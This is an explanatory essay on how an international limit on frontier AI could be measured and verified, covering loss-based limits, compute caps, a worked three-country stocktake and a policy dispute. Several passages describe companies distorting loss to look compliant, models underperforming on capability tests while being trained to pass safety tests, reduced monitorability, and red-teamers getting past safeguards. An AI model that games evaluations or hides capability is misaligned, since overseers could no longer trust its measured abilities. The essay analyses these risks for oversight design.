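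Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, or 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this ratio held for the leading companies, two years under the limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it.

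Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, and it could be wrong in either direction. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into post-training, but post-training might run out of easy gains on an unchanged base model, the model as it stands after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would delay the outcome its supporters most fear by much less than they hope.

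Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, he gives misalignment scores for four Claude models that went through similar post-training. The scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is thin, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

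Pachocki worries about monitoring, and loss may be quite a good measure for that purpose. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes this but replies that the models used as monitors also improve. Neither company has published evidence that settles which effect is larger.

### Making a model look worse

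A company near the limit would want its loss to look higher than it really is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because the logarithm of a zero probability is. An auditor would notice that at once. A smaller distortion could still be enough. Suppose a model at 0.70 learned to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Its loss would rise by

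(13.8 − 0.7) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.13

to 0.83, which looks like a model from before the mathematics results.

Kaplan mentions less obvious methods, such as changing how training winds down at the end or adding a second objective alongside next-token prediction. Developers also have honest reasons to use these methods, so an auditor might find it hard to call them cheating. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a high loss does a company almost no commercial harm. To lower its score on a composite index, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

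Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch the worst cases and that the parties could then improve the standard. They also warn that unused algorithmic advances would build up, as they would under a compute cap.

### Two scores for the same prediction

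*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for its best public model, Fable 5.2, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 predicts text better.

Even with identical text, the scores could differ because of the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens contain more information, so each is harder to predict. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 440,000-byte file, where a byte is roughly one character.

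| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Tokens in the file | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Total loss for the file | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two models predict the file equally well, but if the limit were 0.85 per token, only A would be in breach. A could also get back above the limit by switching to B's tokeniser and training a new model that predicted no worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, because the file has the same number of bytes whichever tokeniser a company uses.

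The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in the old ones. The improvement since GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the change of tokeniser.

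Losses per byte are comparable only if the companies measure them on the same text. Repetitive code is much easier to predict than a novel, so a model tested on code would have a lower loss per byte than an equally good one tested on fiction. The shared text would also need to be a broad mix, because a company that trained mostly on code would do relatively well if the text were mostly code. Ivanov's results suggest that the exact mix matters less than one might expect, at least for open models.

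### What a common test would need

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The text would have to be secret, written after the models' training data ended, and long enough to estimate the average loss precisely. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens would give the average to within about 0.01. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real sample should be several times larger.

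Running the test takes little compute. Scoring a million tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or about three minutes on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. An international body could therefore use new text for every test, which would limit the damage from leaks. As with a composite index, it would need a few unchanged reference models to keep the limit consistent.

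A scoring rule would have to specify the unit, the mix of texts and how much earlier text the model can see, because models predict better with more context. It would also have to define when pretraining ends. Kaplan points out that a company could move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning phase, after the official measurement. The body could prevent this by testing several saved versions of each model, including the final one.

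A loss test requires access to base models, which the leading companies rarely release, and to models that the public has never seen. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, almost level with Fable 5.2, and one with a loss of 0.225 by November. A test limited to released models would have missed that progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies with access similar to staff. These evaluators could run a loss test if the companies allowed it, but governments would want a say in choosing them.

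Finally, the parties would need another measure alongside loss to cover post-training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a composite index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise proposes tracking AI's share of the work on new models and whether monitoring is improving.

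Two limits together would have worked better for OpenAI's earlier models than either one alone. Suppose the parties had prohibited any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145. GPT-4o and o1 would have complied, GPT-4.5 would have breached the loss limit, and o3 the capability limit. The loss test would have stopped GPT-4.5 before post-training began, but o3's score could have been measured only after the model was built.

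## Judging national pledges against the reference point

Whichever yardstick the parties choose, they have to turn several countries' figures into one collective result. Total chips and research compute add up, as emissions do, but for a cap on each training run or a capability ceiling, only the highest figure counts. If each x is one country's figure, then

result for total chips or research compute = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

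result for a cap per run or a capability ceiling = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

### Fair shares and partial compliance

Once the parties agree on a total amount of compute, they can divide it between them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose research compute follows the same ratio, with the US using 90 units and China 10, and the two countries agree to halve the total to 50.

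| Rule for dividing 50 units | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to present use | 45 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 |
| By population, roughly one to four | 10 | 40 |

The first rule halves both countries' research compute. Equal shares would let China's compute grow two and a half times but require the United States to cut its use by 72%. Each side could call its preferred rule fair, much as countries do over emissions.

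A cap per run applies equally to everyone, so there is no total to divide. But the country furthest ahead has to stop, while the others can keep growing until they reach the cap. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, mentions two ways to freeze the frontier. Each company could stay at its present level, or laggards could catch up with the leader and go no further. The leader's government would want the first option, and other governments would want the second.

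Partial compliance also looks worse under a cap per run, because the highest figure doesn't change when anyone other than the leader holds back. Suppose three countries each have a model near the ceiling, and each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If two of the countries withdraw their models, the chance falls to 2%, even though the most capable model is as capable as before. The review should therefore publish the number of models near the limit alongside the highest figure.

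Restraint by the leading country probably matters more than restraint by the others. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. A country further behind has little that others would want to copy, so its restraint wouldn't slow them much.

Measurement errors are also more of a problem when the result is a maximum rather than a total, because independent errors partly cancel out in a total. If three countries all comply, and each has an independent 10% chance that an error puts its figure over the limit, there is a 27% chance that the review will find at least one false breach. With ten countries, the chance is 65%.

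### One stocktake with three countries

Suppose three countries, Ardia, Belmar and Corva, agreed on two reference points a year ago. The first caps each training run at 10^25 FLOP, measured at that year's algorithmic efficiency. Reviewers therefore multiply each run's compute by the efficiency gain since then, using a factor of 3, with a range of 2 to 6. The second prohibits any model that would succeed on at least half of all month-long AI research projects. To check this, each country's best model attempts 40 such projects.

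Ardia and Belmar open their records to auditors, who can confirm a declared run to within 30%. Corva doesn't, and outside estimates confirm its figure only to within a factor of two.

| | Ardia | Belmar | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run declared | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Error margin | 30% | 30% | Factor of two |
| Corrected for efficiency | 3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
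| Range with both uncertainties | 1.4 × 10^24 to 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Compute reading | Under the cap | Over the cap | Not settled |
| Projects completed | 28 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 95% interval for success rate | 55% to 82% | 7% to 29% | 29% to 58% |
| Capability reading | Over the ceiling | Under the ceiling | Not settled |

All three declared runs are below 10^25 FLOP, so without the efficiency correction they would all have complied with the compute cap. With the correction, Belmar's run is at 2.4 times the cap and sets the collective result on compute. Ardia's model is the most dangerous and sets the collective result on capability, but reviewers who measured only compute would have praised Ardia.

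The parties also have to judge the pledges for the coming year. Suppose Ardia pledges to train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, Corva nothing above 3 × 10^24 and Belmar nothing above 5 × 10^24. If efficiency triples again, the correction at the next meeting will be 9, and the largest run the pledges allow will be equivalent to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.5 times the cap. Belmar could reduce that to 2.7 times by matching Corva's pledge. Further cuts by Belmar would not lower the figure unless Corva also made cuts, and both would have to come down to about 1.1 × 10^24 to close the gap. Each would therefore have a reason to wait for the other. This is less of a problem with emissions, because every tonne cut helps, whoever cuts it.

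### What to report when the readings disagree

The review shouldn't average the compute and capability results, because Ardia and Belmar would then both look acceptable. For Ardia, it should report that the country kept to the compute cap but has a model above the capability ceiling. The capability finding should decide what happens next, since the cap was only a stand-in for capability.

Reviewers would still want to know how a small run produced such a capable model. Ardia might have hidden a larger run, distilled from a model that predates the agreement, or found better post-training methods. Its developer might also have trained on leaked test projects. Auditors could look for a hidden run in the developer's logs, and the panel could repeat the test with new projects. Until they finish, the parties should treat the model as over the ceiling, even though Ardia will lose a few months if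 that turns out to be wrong.

Belmar has broken the cap, and its model's low test score shouldn't excuse that, because the parties chose a cap partly to cover dangers that tests miss. Post-training may soon raise the score, so the panel should test the model again in a few months. It should also check that Belmar tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

Corva's case is hard to resolve. Even if it opened its records and auditors confirmed its figure to within 30%, the corrected range would still run from 2.8 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly because nobody knows the efficiency gain precisely. Better testing could resolve the case, but if the model's true success rate is 42.5%, the panel would need about 170 projects to show that the rate is below half. Meanwhile, the review should report that Corva hasn't shown that it complies.

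### Rules that combine the measures

The parties could combine compute and capability in several ways, and the choice changes who is in breach.

| Rule | Ardia | Belmar | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding either limit is a breach | Breach | Breach | Not settled |
| Only exceeding both is a breach | Complies | Complies | Not settled |
| Runs declared above 10^25 FLOP trigger a capability test, which decides | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
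| Runs declared above 5 × 10^23 FLOP trigger the test | Breach | Complies | Not settled |

Using compute to decide which models to test, and capability to judge them, saves a lot of testing, but it works only if the compute threshold is far below the level where danger might begin. Anthropic has proposed something similar for American law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. The revenue and spending criteria protect small companies, but they would work poorly in a stocktake, because a state laboratory may have no revenue and can hide its spending.

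The alternative is to limit how companies use compute and adjust the limit according to measured capability, as Lifland and colleagues proposed in August 2026. Their example minimums for outside customers and safety research would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by using it to get ahead of competitors, and auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research.

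Lifland and colleagues don't give a formula for the adjustment, but the one by Greenblatt used earlier can illustrate it. Suppose the parties want models to gain no more than 10 index points a year, and last year they gained 14. If the gain in points is proportional to software progress and companies' labour stays the same, research compute would have to fall to

(10 ÷ 14)^(1 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 47%

of its previous level. If the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.45, it would have to fall to 19%. The parties don't need to know which is right, because they can cut to 47%, measure again and cut further if progress is still too fast. This makes the rule more forgiving than a fixed cap, though the parties would always be responding to progress that had already happened.

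### The dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project

In late November 2026, two camps that both wanted to slow AI down disagreed publicly about which measure to use. Amodei's outline for American legislation would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Lifland and several co-authors, would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

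Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how companies build it, so the right choices can make those risks "very small". On that view, a rule should stop careless developers and let careful ones continue, but a compute cap slows both. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

He also wants a waiting period to limit how fast AI can improve AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks and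 is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards work.

These steps came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company took some costly precautions and kept going, which is one example of what can happen when a developer reports reaching a capability threshold. A stocktake would need agreement on the consequences before anyone reached a threshold.

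In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project supports much of the outline, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It also likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. It mainly objects to relying on what it calls safety-case-based pacing, under which a company must stop unless it can convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control.

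Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Blocking dangerous deployments also does not prevent theft. A company that comes close to building a dangerous model may already have produced algorithms that would let a less careful thief build one.

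Westover also argues that a promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice and so shows that a company means it. This argument matters even more between countries. Westover suggests a six-month lag before companies can use new models for AI research, or a limit on research compute, perhaps at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Unlike a percentage of current compute, that limit wouldn't grow with the company, and a stocktake could add up the amounts across countries.

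The group has modelled how far several of these measures would delay dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
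| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the company's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei describes the same six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, since a delay can set one company back a lot without slowing the field.

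Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and no progress happens during the waits, a 14-day wait per generation adds up to 84 days of delay. This is more generous than Lifland's estimate, but Häggström still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

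The modelled delays all come from one side of the dispute and have wide uncertainty. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the same group's model has AI improve more slowly at judging whether research results have real value. That one change moves the date when AI can outperform top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a difference of 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of months for each, though the estimate for the compute cap refers to a different milestone.

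An economist's model casts doubt on the need to cut compute for capability research at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If the probability of catastrophe is 75% when development runs at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers it to 51%. A 25% probability falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. If the model is right, the AI Futures Project's plan to shift compute towards customers could take it away from where it does the most good. But the model assumes that more safety research makes AI safer at a known rate, whereas Westover argues largely from how little anyone knows about demonstrating safety.

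Amodei's side has a similar problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that careful operation will also be enough for much more capable ones.

The deepest disagreement may be over timing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Amodei says much less about such an agreement in the November essay, although his September plan included coordination with China.

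For a stocktake in the next year or two, the AI Futures Project has the better argument. Rival governments can audit research compute, if imperfectly, without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A safety case would require that agreement in every review. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on but also fairly easy to game. Leicht would eventually combine them in sequence with safety standards and speed limits. That seems sensible, because a compute cap doesn't show when the parties can safely loosen it.

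### When the parties may relax a limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews other treaties, including the main nuclear arms agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them specifies the conditions under which its goal would be met and the restrictions could end. They mostly set time limits and rules for leaving.

Finke grades seven possible approaches for an agreement that caps training compute. A good condition should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has fallen, and the parties should be able to verify it. It should also leave countries enough sovereignty to accept the treaty, and it should have worked in earlier agreements.

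| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
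| Conditions decided later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as most important, and only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. But that progress is hard to test. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got it to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties had accepted the first result as grounds for raising the cap, they would have learned within a week that they were wrong.

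The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke points out that good behaviour by limited models is weak evidence of how unlimited ones would behave, and that somebody who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly how long it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre so far. The notice would give the remaining parties a chance to respond if a country outside the agreement was catching up.

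During those five years, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap to offset gains in efficiency while also working out when to raise it. The default is also risky, because extending the limits requires agreement, and a country that wants them to end can withhold it. Keeping the limits in force until the parties agree on conditions would be safer, but fewer countries might sign.

### What countries would choose to report

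Ardia could truthfully tell the stocktake that its largest run was far below the cap, and Belmar could truthfully say that its best model was far below the ceiling. The more measures there are, the easier it is for a country to find one that makes it look compliant. Suppose a country is over the limit but has a 30% chance of appearing to be under it on any one measure. With five independent measures to choose from, it has an 83% chance of appearing to be under the limit on at least one. The parties should therefore settle the list of measures before the tests and require every country to report its results on all of them, including the bad results.

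Penalties can also discourage testing. Westover warns that if dangerous results block a model, companies have a reason to avoid risky tests, such as those for cyberattacks, and to release fewer models to the public. Governments might then underestimate what AI can do. In a stocktake, a country that skips a required test should be treated like one that fails it.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of the results secret. In the worked example, anyone who saw both figures would learn that Ardia had achieved far more than Belmar with an eighth of the compute, and spies would know whose algorithms to steal. The panel needs the exact numbers, but it could publish only whether each run was below a third of the cap, between a third of the cap and the full cap, or above it. Even that would reveal something, so some countries would probably insist on releasing only the panel's verdict.

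A company also has an incentive for its model to score low on the tests for a capability ceiling and high on any safety test that would let the parties relax the limit. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting a relaxation condition, whatever the condition's purpose. Assessors would have to watch for underperformance on the capability tests and for training aimed at the safety tests, possibly in the same model.

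Making individuals answerable for false reports would help. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they haven't used undisclosed outside compute or classed capabilities research as something else. Executives could still lie, or staff could deceive them, but a chief executive who is liable for the statement has a strong reason to check it first. A government's report would need an equivalent, such as a named official who signs it and answers the panel's questions.

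Some countries won't report. New climate pledges under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. Climate reviewers can estimate most of what is missing, and a small country's emissions barely change the total. But if the country with the largest training run doesn't report, no one can tell from the other countries' figures whether the world is under the cap.
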